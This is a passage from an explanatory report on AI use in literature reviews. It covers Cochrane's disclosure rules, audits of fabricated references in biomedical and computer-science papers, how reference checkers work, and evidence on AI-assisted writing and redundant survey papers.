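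The break-even calculation supports this idea, because a shared database spreads the work of setup and checking over every review that uses it. Ten reviews that each draw on the same 200 malaria trials would need one careful check of each trial instead of up to ten. A shared database would also make further checks worthwhile, such as searching the whole collection for retracted or fraudulent papers. Reynolds, in *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, is concerned that AI-generated fake papers will undermine evidence syntheses, and extracting data from a fake trial faster wouldn't help with that.

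If a wrong number gets past the shared database's check, every review that uses the database repeats it. Comparing the reviews won't reveal the error, whereas it could if each team had extracted the data separately. Different reviews also need different details. A database designed for treatment effects might not record how families travelled to the clinic, which could matter for a review of access to care. The proposal would therefore work best for standard facts about trials, and reviewers would still have to judge eligibility and bias for their own questions.

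Cochrane is also cautious because it wants to stay independent of industry. Private companies make most of the tools, and few publish how their models work. The editor-in-chief warns that outsiders can't check whether such a tool disproportionately includes trials that favour one drug company. A public database would make such bias easier to detect, since anyone could compare it with trial registers.

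### Who is responsible and what authors must disclose

Cochrane allows AI in its reviews under conditions it set out in November 2025 with the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (a health-care evidence organisation based in Australia) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Their joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review, and requires a person to oversee it. Authors are responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI.

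Authors have to disclose any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. This includes deciding which studies are eligible, assessing bias, extracting data, combining results, rating the certainty of the evidence and drafting text on its overall strength. They should report:

- the tool's name, version and date of use
- which parts of the review it affected
- evidence that it is suitable for this particular review, and how they validated it
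- any financial or other interest they have in it
- its limitations and their likely effect

Authors generally don't have to report AI use that only improves spelling, grammar or structure. That exemption is reasonable only if such edits preserve the meaning, and in the essay experiment by Abdulhai's team they sometimes changed it.

The statement also helps explain why Cochrane's pilots were slow. Flemyng and colleagues acknowledge that review authors may have to pilot a tool within their own review, which takes time and skill before there is any benefit. They say authors can sometimes justify a tool instead by citing a well-justified use in an earlier review of similar scope. Flemyng told The New Republic in *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* that there wasn't enough evidence for a "blanket roll-out" of any of these tools. In the same article, Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist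 in systematic reviews, objected that the guidance covers what to do but not how to do it.

Flemyng and colleagues consider AI promising as a second screener in rapid reviews, where a single person often screens the abstracts and misses an estimated 13% of relevant studies. Suppose an AI screener misses 10%, and the team keeps every study that either one selects. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 1.3% (0.13 × 0.10). But a vague abstract is likely to mislead both, so the improvement would be smaller. This arrangement is still safer than replacing the human screener, because the AI can add studies but can't remove any.

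### How much people check

All of these rules rely on people checking what the AI produces. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, to try CoSLR, a review program that runs on GPT-4o. CoSLR stops at the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report, and continues only after the user approves.

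Participants used the program for about 15 minutes, and most expected it to save them time. When asked whether they trusted its summaries without additional human checking, 35% chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Those who trusted unchecked summaries more also tended to expect larger time savings (a correlation of 0.30). They may have planned to skip the checking, in which case part of the expected saving would come from lower standards. But the correlation is modest, and people who liked the program may have rated everything higher. Islam and colleagues measured opinions, not how carefully anyone would check a real review. Their results show that requiring people to click an approval button isn't enough to convince them that the output needs checking.

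Records of actual use give a slightly different picture. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater scientific expertise. That is encouraging, but follow-ups are an imperfect measure of checking, because some concern style and a careful scientist may open the paper instead of asking the chatbot again.

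### Time saved across science

In a survey published in September 2026, 637 scientists in the US and UK reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week in research generally, not just in reviewing (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, in *AI in Science*, a project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech). Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that this average covers only scientists who reported a net saving, so the average for all 637 is presumably lower. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the survey recruited through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users. The savings are also the scientists' own estimates rather than measured times.

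Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already account for checking, someone who spends a quarter of them on it keeps a little over five.

About 44% of the scientists said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on science will depend on how well people can remove these new bottlenecks.

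AI can draft a literature review much faster than people can verify it, and checking whether the review missed an important study can mean repeating the search.

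## Audits of published papers for fabricated references and AI-written text

Anyone can expose a fabricated reference by searching for its title, so almost none would reach print if authors checked AI output carefully. Several teams have therefore searched published papers for references to works that don't exist. Their counts show how often authors, peer reviewers and editors all skipped this easy check, but don't measure how well a paper treats the literature.

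### The Lancet audit

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published one of the largest of these audits, *Fabricated citations*, a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues. They examined open-access articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, from January 1, 2023 to February 18, 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) gives the totals as 2,471,758 papers and 125.6 million references. The team checked only the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article it lists.

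CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a team used a program to check papers for fabricated references. The program looked up the article linked to each reference's identifier and compared its details with those in the reference. If they didn't match, a series of filters removed harmless discrepancies, such as an abbreviated title. The program then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Google Scholar, Crossref (a register of scholarly publications) and OpenAlex (an open index of research). The team counted a reference as fabricated if the program found it in none of these, and as an ordinary error if it appeared under a different identifier.

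The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About 91% of these papers had only one or two, but in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the program checked were fabricated. The fabricated ones fitted the paper's narrow topic, used the names of real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024. A peer reviewer could easily have mistaken them for recent papers he or she had missed.

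The program's precision was 91%. If that holds for all 4,046 references in the count, roughly 360 of them are real. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the team validated its approach on 500 records. In the same article, Cochrane's Ella Flemyng called the findings serious but objected that the letter omits considerable detail about the methods.

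News reports gave two measures of the increase, which are easy to confuse.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The widely reported twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold, from 3.5 to 36 per 10,000. The number of references rose more because affected papers also contained more fabricated references on average, about 1.6 in early 2026 compared with 1.1 in 2023.

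Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to Columbia University School of Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Many of these papers were only months old, and their publishers may not have known about the problem. But until publishers correct the papers, other authors can copy the fake references. Topaz says some of these references already appear in systematic reviews that inform patient care. They are presumably background citations, since reviewers can't extract data from a study that doesn't exist, unless a reviewer relied on another paper's description of the study.

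Experts disagree about what publishers should do. In a commentary on the letter, former medical journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference, because its authors took responsibility for the whole text. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate for one or two references that are incidental to the findings. His distinction makes sense for a clinical trial, whose results don't depend on the references in its introduction, but it is harder to apply to a literature review, where the cited studies are the evidence.

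### Why reviews have a higher rate

Reviews did worse than other papers in the Lancet audit, at 16.7 per 10,000 compared with 10.6. These rates almost certainly count papers with fabricated references, not the references themselves. Across the whole audit, 11.4 papers per 10,000 had a fabricated reference, which fits the two rates if about 13% of the papers were reviews. The audit found 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. If the two rates counted references, 95% of the papers would have to be reviews to produce that average, which is impossible for a general biomedical archive.

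Reviews were therefore 57% more likely than other papers to contain at least one fabricated reference, but they also cite more. If every reference has the same small chance of being fabricated, a paper with twice as many references is about twice as likely to contain a fabricated one. The whole difference would then be explained if reviews had about 57% more references with a PubMed identifier than other papers.

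In AI research, the difference in length is much greater than that. The 50 survey papers examined in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) average 186 references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) extracted an average of 42 from papers at language-processing conferences. If biomedical reviews differ from other biomedical papers by even half as much, each reference in a review is less likely to be fabricated than one in an ordinary paper. The audit's figures are thus weak evidence that review authors are more careless. They still matter to readers, who are more likely to come across a fabricated reference in a review.

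### What the audit can't show

Topaz and colleagues couldn't determine who or what invented the references. The possible causes they mention are careless use of AI, intentional misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. For example, 11 papers in one surgical journal shared the same two core authors and together contained 15 fabricated references. A paper mill may also use an LLM, so these explanations overlap.

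The timing of the rise fits AI as the cause only loosely. The team points out that medical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, and that the sharp rise began in mid-2024. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so with that delay, a rise would be expected in mid-2023. Researchers may have taken another year to start using chatbots for references, or the rise may have depended on a different kind of tool.

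The audit also can't show how many fabricated references the program missed, because the team estimated the program's precision but not its recall. The audit excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, which probably include most of the fabrications. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so the program could detect a fabricated reference only if it carried an invented identifier or one belonging to another article. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that software at publishers or PubMed Central had attached many of these identifiers by matching references too loosely.

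### Counting the excess over earlier years

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a method that doesn't need identifiers. They collected 111 million references from PubMed Central and the preprint repositories arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law). Their program searched for each title in large databases, used GPT-4o-mini to remove references to things other than academic works, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

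Some real references always fail such a search because they contain a typing error or cite an obscure source. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of references that failed before LLMs came into use and attributed any later increase to hallucination, without labeling individual references as fabricated. If 1% failed in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, for example, they would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references were hallucinated.

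By August 2025 the estimated share was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The team estimates 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the team had checked a 10% sample.

This is far more than the Lancet audit found in the same archive. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz's rate of 51.3 per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of the references checked, a twentieth of Zhao's 0.27%. The Lancet audit checked only references with identifiers, which must explain much of the gap, because one would expect most fabrications to be among the references it left out. But Zhao's method could also overestimate the rate, because it attributes failed searches from any new cause to AI. For instance, if authors now cite more very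 recent work that databases haven't yet listed, some of the excess failed searches are for real papers. The true figure for PubMed Central probably lies between the two.

Zhao and colleagues have better evidence than the Lancet team that AI is the main cause. The arXiv subfields with higher estimated use of LLMs in writing tended to have higher rates of hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held for individual papers. The steepest rise in hallucinated references again began in mid-2024, which Zhao and colleagues suggest may reflect the arrival of AI search tools and research assistants that produce citations automatically.

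Most affected papers contained only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references failed the search rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half failed rose by only 0.1 points. This looks more like authors accepting a chatbot's suggestions without checking them all than like wholesale fraud. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers, so they may also have been less able to recognise that a title doesn't exist.

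Editors and peer reviewers caught few of the errors. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

A *Nature* analysis by Naddaf and Quill, published in April 2026, estimated that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid references generated by AI, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). Neither this estimate nor Zhao and colleagues' figure of 146,932 directly confirms the other, because the first is a number of publications and the second is a number of references.

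### Conference papers and AI surveys

Audits of computer science papers have been smaller, but people checked the suspicious references by hand. Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from three major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. The number that cited a non-existent work rose from 20 (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025. They searched mainly for references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences' own archive, so they probably missed other fabricated references.

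*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated references that the AI-detection software company GPTZero found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 hallucinated references in 14 computing-education papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them at the SIGCSE TS 2026 conference.

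The audit most relevant to literature reviews also shows that such audits can be wrong. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on LLMs could not be traced. After a reader questioned the figures, he repeated the audit and withdrew the claim in November. The repeat audit found 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%.

Most of the original errors arose because İlter's first program read the references from PDF files. When a PDF lost the space after an identifier, the program read the next word as part of the identifier and reported that the identifier didn't exist. It also mistook fragments of tables for references, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. Of the 939 citations it classified as leading nowhere, at least 652 were correct references to real works, and none were among the 13 fabrications. For the second audit, İlter read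 the references from the papers' source files.

| Audit | Papers examined | Share with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.36% |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE TS 2026 | 2.3% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language-processing conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| İlter | Surveys of LLMs, September 2025 to January 2026 | 8% |

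The surveys have the highest share of papers with fabricated references, but this rests on only four of 50, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 19%. Only 0.14% of the surveys' references were fabricated, well below Zhao's estimate of 0.39% for arXiv as a whole. Because surveys have long reference lists, a larger share of them can contain a fabricated reference even when a smaller share of their references is fabricated. Two surveys contained 11 of the 13 fabrications, so most of these authors evidently managed their references well.

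### How automatic checking works

A reference checker splits each reference into title, authors, venue and identifiers, and then looks for a matching record. İlter's second program is a good example because it is cautious about what it concludes:

1. If the reference has a DOI, the standard identifier for publications, the program retrieves the title registered for it and compares the two titles.
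2. If that doesn't confirm the reference, the program does the same with any arXiv identifier.
3. If neither identifier works, it searches Crossref and OpenAlex.
4. It records the result as verified, partly matching or not found, with separate categories for wrong identifiers, web pages and software, and searches that failed for technical reasons.

Databases sometimes refuse automated requests, so a failed search doesn't prove that a paper is missing. A program that treats it as proof will flag honest authors' references as fabricated.

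Titles rarely match letter for letter, so checkers measure how similar they are. A common formula, which Sakai and colleagues used, is

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other, and $|s_1|$ and $|s_2|$ are the titles' lengths. Suppose a review cites "Phone reminders and missed appointments", and the database contains only "Text reminders and missed appointments". Turning "Phone" into "Text" takes five changes and the longer title has 39 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 5/39, or 87%. İlter's threshold is 85%, so the formula alone would match the citation to the wrong paper. His program therefore also requires every important word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record, and it rejects this match because "Phone" has none.

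Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified by hand that 71 references were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from a wrong DOI to a paper that nobody could find.

| Checker | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
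| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The best checkers missed very few faulty references but flagged about half of the sound ones. HalRef did worst, perhaps partly because its developer designed it for one family of conferences with a fixed page layout. The test is small, but false alarms are a general problem because fabricated references are rare. At the rate İlter found in AI surveys, 10,000 references would include about 14 fabricated ones. A checker that wrongly flagged only 1% of the real references would produce about 100 false alarms, and HalluCiteChecker, which wrongly flagged the fewest references in this test, would produce about 2,800.

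The Lancet team reached 91% precision only by filtering out almost every doubtful case, so it probably missed many fabrications. An editor who wants to catch more of them needs someone to sort through the false alarms. Sakai and colleagues' results suggest starting with the papers that have the most flagged references. Only 5% of papers with one flagged reference contained a fabricated reference, compared with 61% of papers with four.

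### Errors that pass the check

Some fabricated references are hard to detect because most of their parts are real. İlter calls these chimeric references, and nine of the 13 fabrications he found were of this kind. One cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper about having a model improve its own output. The arXiv identifier is correct, so a reader who follows it finds a real paper on the right subject, but the authors' names are invented and the title has "with GPT-4" added to it.

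Comparing the authors' names, which should expose such references, flagged only two of the nine in this audit. In five cases the title had changed so much that the program never found the original paper and had no names to compare. İlter found most of the nine by reading the entries. He may have missed some too, since Claude helped him reach the verdicts and no second person checked them independently.

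Fabricated references are harder to detect once other papers copy them. If several papers cite a fabricated work, Google Scholar may give it its own entry, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. Their program accepted a title as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing it, so it would have missed a fabricated reference that enough authors had copied.

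A reference checker tests only whether a cited publication exists and whether its details are right. It can't detect a missing study or a source that doesn't support the claim it is cited for, and it accepts references to fraudulent papers that journals have published. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are a bigger problem than invented ones. If journals start to require automatic checks, as Topaz and colleagues recommend, fabricated references could fall sharply without reviews becoming any more reliable in these other respects.

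### How many papers show signs of AI writing

Far more authors use AI for writing than leave fabricated references in their papers. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) analysed the full text of about 1.2 million papers in PubMed Central. They estimate that 77% of biomedical papers from 2025 show signs of AI assistance, rising to 89% in December.

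Their method relies on 379 words that became unusually common after ChatGPT appeared, such as "delves" and "potential". For each word, they extended its trend from 2018–2022 to estimate how many papers would contain it if LLMs didn't exist. Let $p$ be that expected share, $q$ the share that actually contains the word, $p_{\text{LLM}}$ its share among AI-assisted papers, and $\beta$ the share of papers that had AI assistance. Then

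$$q = (1-\beta)\,p + \beta\, p_{\text{LLM}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{q-p}{p_{\text{LLM}}-p} \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

The last step holds because $p_{\text{LLM}}$ can't be more than 1. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%, so at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%, must have had AI assistance. For a better estimate, the team counted papers that contained any word from a larger group. If the group is well chosen, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of its words, so $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to the true share. In simulations where the true share was known, this procedure was off by less than two percentage points.

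The estimate doesn't separate light editing from drafting, because $\beta$ includes papers in which an LLM polished one paragraph as well as papers it wrote entirely. A single changed word can reveal the assistance. Several of the team's other findings suggest that much of this assistance is help with language. The estimate for 2025 was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere. In random passages of 255 words from December 2025, it was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. Holzwarth and colleagues also list a survey of 5,229 researchers from spring 2024, in which 28% had used AI to edit a paper and only 8% to write a first draft.

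The method assumes that human vocabulary would have continued along its earlier trend. But people may pick up words from chatbots, which would raise the estimate, or avoid words that sound like AI, which would lower it. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) points out that counting such words can't show whether more authors are using LLMs or LLMs are becoming harder to detect if the method assumes that AI assistance always makes the words more frequent by the same factor.

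A detector that classifies whole passages gives a much lower figure. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, posted in January 2026, Richard She of Nanyang Technological University ran the commercial detector Pangram on papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals. Pangram classified at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of the 5,077 papers from 2025 and in none of 1,000 papers from 2021. Six papers appeared to be entirely AI-generated, and none of them disclosed using AI.

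The choice of journals must explain part of the gap between 12.4% and 77%, since several of the 13 are among the most selective in biology. Most of the rest is probably papers in which an LLM changed some wording or people rewrote an LLM's draft. She found that authors with one fully AI-generated paper tended to have others with AI-written passages, so heavy use seems concentrated in certain laboratories.

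Neither figure is a good estimate for literature reviews. Pangram's results cover research articles, and Holzwarth and colleagues kept only papers with an introduction, methods, results and discussion, a structure that most narrative reviews don't have.

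## How many review papers appear and how much they repeat each other

A review can be accurate and well written but add very little because others have recently reviewed the same studies. LLMs make such redundant reviews much easier to produce, but researchers were publishing them in large numbers long before LLMs could write. A rise in their number therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible.

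### Redundant reviews before AI

*The Mass Production of Redundant, Misleading, and Conflicted Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* (Ioannidis, 2016) is the best-known account of redundant reviews before AI. The number of systematic reviews published each year grew about 28-fold between 1991 and 2014, while the number of all items in PubMed grew 2.5-fold. Some of this growth may have occurred because more authors began to call their reviews systematic. But relabelling doesn't explain the 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for depression published between 2007 and 2014, about two a month.

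Ioannidis describes many of these articles as easily produced publishable units or marketing tools. Many had authors with industry ties, and the results of these articles tended to suit the sponsor. He concludes that possibly the large majority of systematic reviews and meta-analyses are unnecessary, misleading or affected by conflicts of interest. This is an informed estimate, since nobody could have assessed some 300,000 articles one by one. The motives he describes had nothing to do with AI, but LLMs make them easier to act on.

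Researchers can measure how far reviews repeat each other by comparing the studies they include. *Cemented vs Uncemented hemiarthroplasties for femoral neck fractures* examined 11 systematic reviews of whether surgeons should use bone cement in partial hip replacements. Six of the 11 had appeared in 2019 and 2020. Its measure was the corrected covered area:

$$\text{CCA} = \frac{N - r}{rc - r}$$

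Here $c$ is the number of reviews, $r$ is the number of different studies they include, and $N$ is the total number of inclusions, counting a study once for every review it appears in. Suppose three reviews of text-message reminders include ten studies each, with 15 different studies in total. The CCA is (30 − 15) / (45 − 15), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the reviews had no studies in common and 1 if all three included the same ones.

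The 11 hip reviews scored 0.22, which falls in the highest category of overlap. They all address the same question, but the score isn't higher because older reviews can't include newer trials and reviewers differ about which trials qualify.

Some repetition is useful. A second team may catch the first team's mistakes, and important new trials can justify a new review. Otherwise, repetition mainly wastes time that researchers could have spent on something else. *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews* adds that redundant reviews could make people distrust systematic reviews in general.

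### The rise in computer science surveys

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* that AI has made the problem much worse. A DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack disables a website by flooding it with requests, and they think AI-written surveys similarly overwhelm researchers' attention.

Researchers collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 whose titles contained a word such as "survey", "review" or "overview". The number of these papers and their average score from an AI-text detector both rose every year, and faster from about 2022. The researchers also found a growing number of authors who had posted over three surveys in one month with fewer than two collaborators. Some had little or no earlier work in the field they were reviewing.

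The finding about prolific authors is the most suspicious, because few people can read enough to write four good surveys in a month. The overall count is weaker evidence. A search for "review" in titles also finds papers about code review, and a search for "survey" also finds questionnaire studies. Lin and colleagues also count surveys without dividing by the total number of papers, and submissions to arXiv as a whole grew from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

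#### What the detectors measured

Because detectors make mistakes, Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other detectors. The table shows how much the surveys' AI scores grew from one year to the next.

| Detector | 2020–2021 | 2021–2022 | 2022–2023 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive | 23% | 11% | 31% | 42% |
| MAGE | 16% | 19% | 71% | 53% |

Both detectors' scores rose by more than a third between 2020 and 2022, although ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Something else must have raised them, perhaps a change in the surveys' topics or style. The scores grew faster over the next two years, by 86% on one detector and 161% on the other. AI text therefore probably became more common, but the early rise makes it hard to say by how much.

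Readers also can't tell from a high score what the AI did. It may only have polished the English, which evidence from Holzwarth and colleagues suggests is common in biomedical papers.

#### Shared references

Lin and colleagues also compared the reference lists of ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic. On average, two of these surveys shared 60–70% of their references. The overlap was under 40% for pre-2022 surveys on similar topics and under 1% for two surveys picked at random.

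They suggest that the surveys' authors may have relied on the same AI tools. This is plausible, because LLMs tend to name the same famous papers. But ten surveys are a small sample, and overlap also depends on how many papers there are to cite. If only 80 papers exist on a new technique, two careful authors who each cite 60 of them must share at least 40, whereas with 2,000 papers they could share almost none. The later surveys may cover newer or narrower topics, with fewer papers to cite. A better test would compare AI-written and human-written surveys of the same topic from the same year.

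The figure for older surveys also helps in judging Bao and colleagues' AI system, which found 20% of the references in human-written computer science surveys. If two human surveys on similar topics typically share somewhat less than 40% of their references, the system was probably below the human level, but by less than the 20% alone suggests.

#### Five reviews in a month

Lin and colleagues found, for example, more than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol posted within about a month, and call this "absolutely redundant". The protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

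Authors who write at the same time can't see each other's drafts, so some duplication is inevitable in a popular field. Suppose that $n$ authors each pick one of $k$ topics at random. The expected number of pairs who pick the same topic is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2k}$$

If authors each choose one of 100 survey topics at random, 10 authors produce an average of 0.45 pairs of surveys on the same topic, and 20 authors produce 1.9. Doubling the number of surveys therefore roughly quadruples the coincidental matches, and authors who all prefer fashionable topics will produce many more. All six members of Lin's team also co-wrote a survey of AI search agents in 2025, so writing about a very new topic isn't a sign of careless work.

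More worryingly, they observed that several suspected AI surveys of vision transformers, a type of model for analysing images, divided the field into much the same sections, such as architectures and applications. If a survey's main contribution is a new way to organise a field, five surveys with the same obvious outline contribute about as much as one. However, this example isn't systematic evidence, and a human author in a hurry might choose the same outline.

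### More papers, and prose that no longer signals quality

In a much larger study, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed individual authors over time. They analysed 2.1 million preprints of all kinds, posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They dated an author's adoption of LLMs to the first paper whose abstract showed statistical signs of AI text. They then compared the author's monthly output before and after that paper with the output of similar authors who showed no such signs.

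Authors who adopted LLMs increased their output by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to other authors. But the researchers say they can't establish that LLMs caused the increase. They can detect adoption only when someone posts a paper, so an author at the start of a productive period is more likely to count as an adopter. For example, a researcher who finishes a doctorate may post three papers in a few months and use an LLM to edit one of them, but her output would have risen without it.

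Comparing groups of authors gives somewhat better evidence. If LLMs save writing time, people who write in a second language should gain the most. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 40% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. A general rise in productivity wouldn't explain this gap. However, names are only a rough guide to native language, and the detector may be better at identifying heavy LLM users.

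#### Complex writing

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether sophisticated prose still indicates good research. They measured complexity by reversing the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score:

$$\text{reading ease} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Long sentences and long words lower reading ease and so raise complexity. For example, "utilise" counts as more complex than "use", even though they mean the same thing.

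More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 among papers without signs of AI text, but a lower chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, followed the same pattern.

This doesn't show that LLMs make research worse, because authors with weak results may rely on an LLM more. Complex prose would then just be a sign of how much the LLM wrote. Either way, editors can no longer use good writing as a quick sign of care. This is a particular problem for literature reviews, which usually contain no new experiment or dataset that editors could judge instead.

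#### A wider range of sources

More encouragingly, after adopting LLMs, authors cited 12% more books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and 2% less cited, relative to other authors. When LLMs choose references on their own in tests, they strongly favour famous papers, so authors seem either to correct for this or to use tools that search more widely.

The result doesn't rule out the overlap that Lin and colleagues describe. If ten authors all cited the same 50 recent, little-known papers, their average reference would be newer and less famous, but their reference lists would be more alike. The data also end in June 2024, before deep-research assistants were available.

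### AI methods and narrower research

Reviews will also repeat each other if the research they cover becomes less varied. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model classified 310,957 of them as research that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations.

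To compare the range of topics, the team converted each paper's title and abstract into an embedding. For a sample of $n$ papers with embeddings $p_i$, the breadth of topics is the distance from the average embedding $c$ to the paper farthest from it:

$$\text{knowledge extent} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$$

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI study. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws research towards topics with plenty of data.

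Part of the narrowing could come from how it was measured. Every AI paper in the study mentions AI methods in its title or abstract, so the embeddings of these papers tend to be closer together even if one is about skin cancer and another about asteroids. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully identify the cause. Most of the AI in the study is also older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, and the team calls its analysis of the LLM period preliminary. The study is therefore weak evidence about LLM-written reviews. But if it is right that researchers who build on the same work increasingly ignore each other, good reviews are becoming more valuable, because a reviewer can connect their studies.

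AI can also broaden research. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gave biologists structures for proteins that had none. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on those proteins rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. This comparison is better evidence of cause because AlphaFold affected research on one group of proteins far more than on the other. The two studies may have opposite results because AlphaFold supplied missing data, whereas most of the methods that Hao and colleagues studied need a lot of data to begin with.

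### Formulaic papers from one health dataset

Papers also repeat each other when researchers run the same analysis repeatedly on public data. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a large US government health survey. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that each used NHANES to link one factor, such as a vitamin level, to one health condition.

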